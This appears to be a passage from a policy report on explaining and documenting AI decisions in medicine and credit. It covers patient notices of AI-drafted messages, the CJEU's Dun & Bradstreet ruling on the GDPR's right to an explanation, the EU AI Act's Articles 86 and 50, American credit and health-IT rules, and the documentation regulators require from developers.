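These drops are small. With the AI notice, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 82% with the human notice and 81% with none. The researchers found no sign that the notice lowered satisfaction more when the subject was serious. If the results hold for real messages, a hospital that replaced unlabelled human replies with labelled AI replies would raise satisfaction by about 0.2 points, because patients' preference for the AI text would outweigh their dislike of the label.

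In a follow-up survey, 893 respondents ranked five versions of the notice. The shortest was the favourite, with a third of respondents putting it first. It read, "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Cavalier and colleagues conclude that patients prefer brevity, and Duke is adopting this wording.

The favourite notice also names the doctor as the author and does not mention AI, so people may have liked it for reasons other than its length. It would overstate the doctor's role in replies like those in the study, which AI wrote and doctors barely changed. A notice can cause little dissatisfaction because it leaves out information that patients might object to. Researchers could check for this by asking patients afterwards who they think wrote the message.

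The study measured satisfaction with imaginary messages, not trust. A patient may like a reply but still hesitate to stop taking a drug on its advice. Lower trust is not always harmful, since a patient who knows AI drafted a message may read it more carefully and notice a wrong dose. To test how disclosure affects reliance, a study would need to include some messages with mistakes and record how many patients questioned them.

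### Can people act on a counterfactual?

Counterfactual explanations are supposed to help people outside the organisation, and there is some evidence that these people like them. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw either of the other two kinds, which highlight important parts of an image.

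More trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. None of these ratings measures whether a refused applicant could use a counterfactual. The applicant in the credit example might understand hers and still be unable to make the change it describes.

With only the counterfactuals, she might also miss a better ground for complaint. If the missed payment on her record is a mistake, she will not learn of it from them, because correcting it would not be enough to get her the loan. She might learn of it from the feature attribution, which includes missed payments. Even so, she might well rate the counterfactuals as clearer.

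Researchers could test whether explanations help by giving people bank refusal letters based on records with a planted error and counting how many notice the error and ask for a correction. A longer study could follow real applicants to see whether they made the suggested changes and whether the bank then approved their applications.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

An experiment can be evidence against a demand for information only if it tests the reason for that demand. People want some information to make better decisions, and other information because they think organisations owe it to them or because they need it to challenge a result.

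| Demand | Main reason for it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps for clinicians | Better diagnoses | Clinicians do no better with them |
| Warning lights on AI advice | Appropriate reliance | Physicians accept as many wrong answers as before |
| A notice that AI drafted a message | Respect for the patient | The notice misleads patients or does them serious harm |
| Reasons for a refused loan | The ability to contest | Applicants cannot use them to find or correct mistakes |

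Jabbour and colleagues' results seriously weaken the case for heatmaps as protection against biased models, but they don't affect whether a patient should learn that a model read her X-ray. Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosure even though it slightly lowered satisfaction. They believe that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, and that hiding the use of AI would widen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians.

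Cavalier and colleagues cite an objection from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while technical details may overwhelm them. This objection is about how much to say, so a hospital could answer it with a short notice and a way to find out more, or by letting patients choose in advance how much they want to hear. Cavalier and colleagues think the second option would be hard to implement.

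The intensive care clinicians in Toronto wanted explanations partly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Experiments on diagnostic accuracy do not test whether explanations help with this. But a patient may find it harder to question a wrong diagnosis if the doctor passes on a convincing explanation from the AI.

Respect also requires an explanation to be accurate. If a bank owes an applicant reasons, a fluent letter that misstates what lowered her score does not provide them. Experiments can help by testing whether explanations give people true beliefs about the decision, even if those beliefs never improve anyone's predictions.

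## Legal rights of people subject to automated decisions

People in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions, whether or not the explanation leads to a better outcome. The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

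### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's ability to pay. CK took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

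CK had received only a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data about her had equal weight. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that even this information was untrue. The information suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month. Because it explained a different result, she could hardly use the information to contest the refusal.

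An Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the judgment. CK went to court again. This time the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

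- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value

People can use the intervals to tell which errors are worth correcting. If everyone aged 25 to 34 receives the same number of points, a birth date that is wrong by a year usually won't change the score.

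The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the information was true. For this, Dun & Bradstreet would have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose other people's data, and the company considered its method a trade secret. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU how far CK's rights went. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK won in the federal court.

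### The articles behind the case

CK's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and mainly from four of its articles.

| Article | When it applies | What it gives the person |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A company collects data from her | Notice of automated decision-making, with meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences |
| 14 | A company gets her data from somewhere else | The same notice |
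| 15 | She asks | A copy of her data, and the same information |
| 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

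In a case decided by the CJEU (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to it because its clients made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

The German court that heard the case saw that this would leave her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it lacked the information. Brännström and colleagues describe the same problem of answers being spread across organisations.

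The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision when it plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so it is unclear how often loan officers would have to overrule scores before they stopped counting as decisions.

Human review therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for applicants. The Geneva panel rated it essential more often than any other measure. But a bank whose staff seriously consider each case may fall outside Article 22, and its applicants may then lose their right under the GDPR to an explanation of the score. A tool like Sepsis Watch would probably also fall outside Article 22, because a physician decides whether to treat.

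### The explanation the court required

In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and be concise, easy to find and easy to understand.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because according to the court neither is concise and intelligible enough. People need to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can give their view and contest it.

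The CJEU therefore did not adopt the expert's list as it stood. Giving CK the formula would not have been a sufficient explanation. Her data, the value for each factor and the intervals look more useful, because a company can put them into plain words. The CJEU let the Vienna court decide what CK should receive.

Her right to know the weight of each factor is less certain. The CJEU's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions do not bind the court, thought an explanation should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting. The court did not mention weighting in its formal answer. Its judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial press summary, adds that they should understand how the company used that data.

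A bank that uses a complex model, such as a neural network, owes its applicants as clear an explanation as a bank that uses a one-line formula. The judgment does not address companies that cannot explain their own models clearly and accurately. Their safest course may be to choose a simpler model, which the British medical regulators would also prefer if it performed about as well.

### Counterfactuals, accuracy and secrets

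The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, meaning an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It did not require every company to provide one.

The court's wording also covers more than the usual counterfactual. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only that a higher income would have been enough. The applicant would not learn that the company also used her address, although she has a right to know which data it used. A list showing how the result changes as each input varies would fit the judgment better.

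Separately, the court said a person can check her data for errors through her general right of access, which entitles her to a copy of the data. If Dun & Bradstreet had never shown CK the profile the phone company used, she was entitled to see it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable one it had sent her.

The word "actually" in the court's standard matters because Dun & Bradstreet could have produced a flawless feature attribution for the favourable score without explaining why CK was refused.

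The Advocate General wanted people to receive enough information to verify an objective link between the method and the result, but the court's formal answer does not include this requirement. A person who suspects that an explanation is false may therefore depend on a regulator or judge to check it.

A company that considers some of the information about an automated decision secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected and decides how much that person may see. The same applies to information about other people. Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

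The Advocate General expected few real conflicts over secrecy, because people have no right to technical details they could not understand. He also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help a person understand her own. Such examples would meet part of the expert's demand for other people's scores without identifying anyone.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that it effectively did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took the opposite view the same year in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

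They based their case on the wording of the law. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps judges interpret the law but is not binding. Article 22 lists a right to contest a decision but not a right to have it explained. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to provide information about the logic of its automated decisions when it obtains someone's data, usually before it has made any decision, so it can only explain how the system works in general. They argued that Article 15 probably requires no more than that, since it uses the same words.

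Selbst and Powles replied that the information had to be meaningful to the person who received it, and so should at least help her use her rights. This reading is more convincing for Article 15, because a person can make a request after a decision and usually wants to know about her own case.

The CJEU reached a similar conclusion in Dun & Bradstreet. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and reasoned from what people need to contest a decision. Wachter and her colleagues were right that the GDPR does not oblige companies to disclose their full algorithms. But since the ruling, a company can no longer satisfy Article 15 with a general description of its system when someone asks about a decision about them.

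The law may change again. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision.

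The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The right can cover partly automated decisions, such as a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a score. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If another EU law already gives her the same right, she has to use that law instead.

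Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The list includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Medical software usually counts as high-risk under a separate rule, because it belongs to a product that other EU safety laws already regulate. A patient therefore usually has no right under Article 86 to learn what part AI played in reading her scan. Software that decides which emergency patients staff see first is an exception, because Annex III lists it.

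### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal that July, postponed most of them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Notices under Article 50, and formally Article 86 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of content from generative systems already on the market before August |
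| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities |

On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, its original start date according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

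But there are two reasons to doubt that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The first is that it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that its scoring system will not legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

The other reason, which is harder to answer, is a transitional rule. It exempts suppliers and users of a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed duties begin, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026 meets the date condition. Read literally, the rule means a private bank owes no explanation under Article 86 for now, and may never owe one if it keeps the same system.

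Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exemption also lets a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system keep selling the same model without new obligations. A bank that buys an old scoring system in 2029 might therefore be exempt too.

A court could read the exemption more narrowly. The amendment's introductory text presents the exemption as a way to give suppliers time and spare them new certification, and explaining a refusal requires neither. But the rule itself refers to the whole Act and to everyone who operates these systems. The amendment's explanation of the new dates does not discuss Article 86. For now, a refused applicant in the EU has a much stronger case under the GDPR, provided the decision was fully automated or determined by a score.

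She may also not know that an AI system was involved in the decision. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make a decision about them, but that duty is in one of the postponed sections. The right to an explanation has therefore formally taken effect 16 months before the notice requirement that would prompt people to use it.

Penalties for breaching Article 86 are weaker as well. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended text, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 50 but does not list Article 86. Each EU country sets its own penalties for other breaches, so the penalty for refusing an explanation could vary.

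People can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, if their country has one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries had still not appointed all their authorities after the amendment appeared. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Such actions could help people like CK, because few would spend years in court over a phone contract.

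### The right to be told about AI

Article 50 covers disclosure, and most of it is already in force. Companies have to design chatbots and voice assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. They also have to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Organisations that use AI have to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical characteristics. They also have to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for.

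Most of this has little to do with decisions about people. Loan applicants do not interact with the models that score them, nor do patients interact with the software that analyses their scans. According to Kowalski's summary, the Commission's guidelines also exclude automated transcription and cases where a person passes on an AI system's answer. A chatbot that discusses test results with a patient would need a notice. An AI scribe probably would not, nor would a message that AI drafted and a doctor sent, though other laws may require one.

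Some American states have rules specifically for patients. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's health if generative AI wrote them. The messages must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills do not need a label.

California's law makes a large exception for messages that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed. The AI replies in the Duke study would have qualified, although the doctors changed very little in them. Patients who received them would have had no right under this law to know whether a person or an AI had written them.

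The exception gives clinics a reason to have a professional check each message, but it relies on those checks catching errors. In the experiments on over-reliance, physicians often accepted wrong advice even after training, so a reviewed message may still contain the model's mistakes.

Human involvement therefore reduces people's rights to information under several of these rules. It can take a credit decision outside Article 22, a message outside Article 50 and a clinic's reply outside the Californian law. Many of the heart patients wanted a clinician to check the result and also wanted to be told that AI had contributed to it. Most Americans in Pew's survey wanted to be told even about AI used for scheduling, which the Californian law does not cover. For scans, Texas comes closer to what patients ask for because it requires disclosure of AI used for diagnosis.

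### Reasons for a refusal in American credit law

American credit law, by contrast, requires lenders to explain a refusal whether a loan officer, a formula or a neural network made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty is in the Act itself, so regulators cannot remove it by changing their guidance on AI.

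The detailed rules, known as Regulation B, require the lender to give the principal reasons for its decision. Telling an applicant that her score was too low, or that she did not meet the bank's internal standards, is not enough. The woman in the SCHUFA case received her score and a rough outline of the method, which would not have counted as a reason under the American rules.

But the reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may just write "length of residence". The woman in the credit example would learn that her time at her address had harmed her application, but not that she would need another six years there to pass on that factor alone.

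The commentary also describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. For a simple points formula, the first method ranks the factors in the same order as a feature attribution that uses all applicants as the comparison group.

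The second method can change the main reason. In the credit example, suppose that people who just pass earn 50 thousand on average, have lived at their address for three years and have missed one payment. The applicant then loses 80 points for income and only 40 for her address, so income replaces address at the top of the list. Both lists would be accurate, but she could not tell from the notice which comparison the bank had made.

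An applicant in the United States gets less detail than the CJEU requires but usually gets it much sooner, because the lender has to contact her about the refusal. CK had to make a request and then go to court. But American credit law gives the applicant no general right to have a human reconsider the decision. If the refusal was due to a mistake in her credit report, she can dispute it under a separate law.

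### What explanation methods can supply

None of these laws requires a particular explanation method. A company can use feature attributions or counterfactuals to meet some of its duties, but each method leaves something out.

| Legal standard | Feature attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: procedure and principles actually applied | Can show which data counted, but needs plain words and an account of the procedure | A court may accept it, but one change does not show all the data used |
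| GDPR: access to personal data | May reveal a wrong entry, but does not replace a copy of the data | May miss a wrong entry altogether |
| AI Act, Article 86: role of AI and main elements of the decision | Explains the score, not what staff did with it | The same limit |
| AI Act, Article 50, and California's law: notice of AI | No help | No help |
| US credit law: specific principal reasons | Can rank the reasons | Not required, though it could tell the applicant more |

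Feature attributions fit American law best, because a lender can list the features with the largest negative values as its reasons. Those still have to be the real reasons, and LIME's results can vary between runs. If one run gives the largest negative value to income and the next gives it to the applicant's address, the lender would have difficulty defending either as the principal reason.

Counterfactuals fit the purpose of the GDPR better, since they can show a person what would have changed the result. But contesting a decision is different from meeting its conditions. If CK had learned that she would have got the contract at a different address, she could have met that condition by moving. She could also have contested the refusal by arguing that her address was a poor reason to doubt that she could pay €10 a month, but she would have needed a person with the power to overturn it.

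## What regulators require developers to document

CK's case was about what one person could learn about one refusal. A regulator supervising credit agencies has to judge thousands of refusals by several companies for as long as the scoring systems are in use, so it needs evidence it can compare, check and act on.

Suppose two companies sell sepsis alarms, and each says its product catches 80% of cases. The first counts an alarm as correct if the patient develops sepsis within four hours, and the second allows 24 hours. A regulator can't compare the two figures until both companies use the same definition. It also needs records of how each company ran its test, so it can check the figures. It needs a dated document signed by someone at each company before it can act on them, because otherwise the company could later deny what it promised.

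Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives users good reason to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets people work out who is to blame when the output is wrong. Regulators usually need to know who was responsible for a fault to do their job, though an engineer can often fix it without knowing.

### The EU's technical file

Under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system must write a technical file before selling it, update it, and keep it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including:

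- the system's purpose, its general logic, and what its designers optimised it for
- where the training data came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned it
- how the company tested the system, with signed and dated reports
- expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups of people the system is meant for
- foreseeable risks, and what human overseers need in order to do their job
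- later changes to the system, and a plan for monitoring it once it is in use

An accuracy figure for a particular group means little without the number of people it is based on. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases among cancer patients. If it caught 400 of 500 cases, the true rate probably lies between about 76% and 83%, but if it caught four of five, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Annex IV sets no minimum number, so a supplier could technically comply with a figure based on too few cases to be of much use.

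Article 13 requires developers to give deployers a second document, the instructions for use. It covers the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, suitable input data, human oversight and maintenance, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for specific groups.

This article also comes closest to requiring explanations of single outputs. Suppliers must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and the instructions must describe any system features that help explain it. But the Act does not prescribe feature attributions or any other method. A supplier of credit scores might reasonably argue that a bank can interpret a score of 500 if it knows how many past borrowers with that score repaid.

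National authorities can demand the technical file, but they don't routinely receive it. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, suppliers assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company might read the file until something goes wrong. Many medical devices get more scrutiny because an independent body already has to examine them before sale. Gyevnar and colleagues warned in 2023 that the draft Act left room for companies to regulate themselves and gave no guidance on how to certify an algorithm's transparency.

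Technical standards could supply some of that guidance. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. However, *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others appear, each supplier has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate test.

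Suppliers will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. None of these duties applies yet because of the 2026 postponement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. That would leave suppliers of credit-scoring systems three months to use the guidance before their duties begin that December.

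### Medical devices

The transparency principles that the American, British and Canadian device regulators published in June 2024 recommend giving users, patients and others information about a device's purpose, intended patients, role in clinical work, performance and risks, and about gaps in the data behind it. They also cover timing, since a manufacturer might need to tell users about an update when it happens or show a warning at the moment of a decision.

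These principles aren't binding, but the FDA has more influence over what companies submit when they apply to sell a device. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, it recommended that applications describe where the training and test data came from, how the company kept them separate, and how the device performed for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The draft also covered plans for monitoring performance after sale and included an example model card for the public. FDA guidance isn't law, but a company that ignores it risks delay or rejection.

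The FDA publishes only a summary of a company's application. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, generally within 30 days. This legally binding duty comes from older rules for all medical devices.

The 2024 principles call for the logic behind a device's individual outputs only "when available", and British regulators in the 2025 workshops were more interested in overall performance than in single outputs. But American law gives software companies another reason to explain their outputs. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

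The exemption assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for advice will notice when the advice is wrong. The experiments with heatmaps and written explanations give little support for this. An explanation can therefore help a company avoid FDA review, even though it may protect patients less than the review would.

### The label on hospital software

Some of this exempt software came under another American rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health records. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in January 2024, required developers to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they included in a certified product.

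Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what developers had to document: who built the tool and who paid for it, its purpose, risks and limits, its training data, how well it worked, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. These attributes described the tool as a whole, so a physician could not have learned from them why one patient had triggered an alert. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), publicly disclose how they did so.

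Developers had to provide the label from January 2025, but in December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing it in a rule called HTI-5. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The rule removes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers no longer have to review and update this information regularly.

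The main argument for removal was that nobody used the label. ASTP/ONC, as the office was then called, wrote in the proposal that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed a source attribute. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the label. The office had once expected the rule to save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis models, but it found no sign of those savings.

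This reversed ONC's position in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

The evidence for the reversal is thin, because the label had existed for less than a year and hospitals that consulted it had no particular reason to say so publicly. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some commenters pointed out that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose tools and oversee their safety. This fits the interviews, in which clinicians wanted information about a tool's performance and patients before they started using it. However, the label's defenders don't seem to have had any measured benefits to cite either.

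Making developers manage risks can protect patients who have never heard of the label, so a lack of readers would not be an argument against this requirement. For this part of the rule, ONC relied more on the cost to developers and the unfairness of regulating them but not other technology companies with similar products. It also cited a January 2025 presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

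The label might not have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, which only outside testing revealed. At best, a hospital committee would have seen from the label that nobody outside the company had tested the model yet, and would have asked for a local trial.

### Bank models

American bank supervisors started asking for this kind of evidence long before most medical regulators. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The guidance was addressed to banks rather than software developers, but a bank that bought a model was still responsible for validating it and was supposed to get evidence from the supplier on how the model worked and where it might fail.

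SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand a model, have no stake in it and have enough authority to get it changed. These reviewers validated a model by checking whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Banks also had to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings and limits.

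The third part can reveal a fault that no explanation of a single score would show. Suppose a model predicts that 100 of 2,000 borrowers who moved recently will default, but only 40 do. Among 2,000 long-term residents, it predicts 60 defaults and 61 occur. The model is accurate for long-term residents but greatly overestimates defaults among recent movers, so the bank has good reason to re-examine the points it gives for time at an address.

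On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011, with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes many of the same practices, including testing, validation, monitoring and checks on suppliers' models. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. SR 11-7 wasn't law either, but examiners did fault banks that fell short of it.

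The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, but they planned to ask for information about how banks use both. For now, the guidance covers a bank's scoring formula but not an agent that reads payslips and feeds data into the formula, although the agent's mistakes can lead to the same wrongful refusal.

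Its scope also excludes simple rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The bank's formula would probably count as a model if the bank had estimated the 20 points per year of residence from repayment records, but probably not if a manager had made the number up, even though a made-up number needs more checking.

Neither version of the guidance calls for banks to explain individual model outputs to supervisors. Applicants who are refused credit get the reasons under credit law, which the change in guidance does not affect.

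### General-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, separately from the products built on them because these models have no fixed set of uses. Article 53 requires documentation for three audiences.

| Who gets it | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training methods, origin of the data, computing power, energy use and test results |
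| Companies that build products on the model | What it can and can't do, how to integrate it, and some information about its data |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

The documents that model developers write for other companies partly help those that build products on the model. A company that builds a tool for summarising medical records can learn the model's general limits from them, but not how often the model leaves an allergy out of a summary, so it still has to test its own product.

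Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Marcelin notes that the Commission has not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models and instead points developers to a code of practice. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards would.

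California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrower aim. It covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When they release a model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

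They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 would do little to help someone who got bad advice about a headache from a chatbot. A single mistake like this is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and the law doesn't require developers to report how accurately their models answer medical questions.

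### Why test results matter more than explanations

The table sets the rules side by side. The row for banks shows SR 11-7, because its replacement has no enforceable requirements.

| Rules | Explanation of single outputs | Test results | Origin or quality of data | Results for groups of people | Monitoring | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Help for deployers in interpreting outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
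| US device guidance | Logic "when available" | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some cases | Under older device rules |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SR 11-7, until April 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | Yes | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Yes | Yes | No | Most powerful models | Most powerful models |
| SB 53 | No | Summaries for catastrophic risks | No | No | Internal use | Yes |

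Regulators have practical reasons to prefer test results to explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that different explanation methods can give very different accounts of the same data. If one supplier uses Shapley values and another uses LIME, a regulator can't tell whether their explanations differ because of the models or because of the methods. The regulator would need an agreed measure of a good explanation to compare them, but it can count missed cases of sepsis in the same way for both models.

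The explanation method may also need checking. Some methods are themselves AI systems under the Act's definition, and Gyevnar and colleagues worry that the law might treat a model and the tool that explains it as two separate systems. A supplier could then document the model well without anyone having examined the explainer.

Investigating an incident is different because it concerns a single output. If a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, the regulator has to reconstruct what happened. A feature attribution might show that a normal heart rate kept the risk score down. The investigator would also need to know which version of the software was running, whether the heart rate was correct, and whether a nurse ever saw the score. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and those logs are likely to be more useful than an explanation generated afterwards.

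### Do the documents go stale?

Developers keep changing their systems after they write the technical file, so most of the rules require updates. Annex IV calls for a record of changes, and SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model. The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI devices get certain changes approved in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong. It can then update the device within those limits without a new application.

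None of this documentation helps when the software stays the same but the patients change. Suppose one sepsis alert in five is correct in January, but only one in eight by June, because the hospital has started admitting patients with less severe illnesses. The developer's file would be as accurate as before, and only someone tracking how many alerts were correct would notice the drop.

Continuous monitoring is therefore the best reply to the objection, but it is difficult. If a physician treats a patient early because of an alert, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm. A hospital that counted these cases as false alarms could switch off an effective tool. It can get a cleaner comparison by running a new version for a while without showing clinicians its alerts, as Duke did before launch.

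After HTI-5, more of this work is left to American hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, ask for them again with every update, and keep records of the alerts that staff override. A large hospital network can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to do the monitoring.

### Small firms and trade secrets

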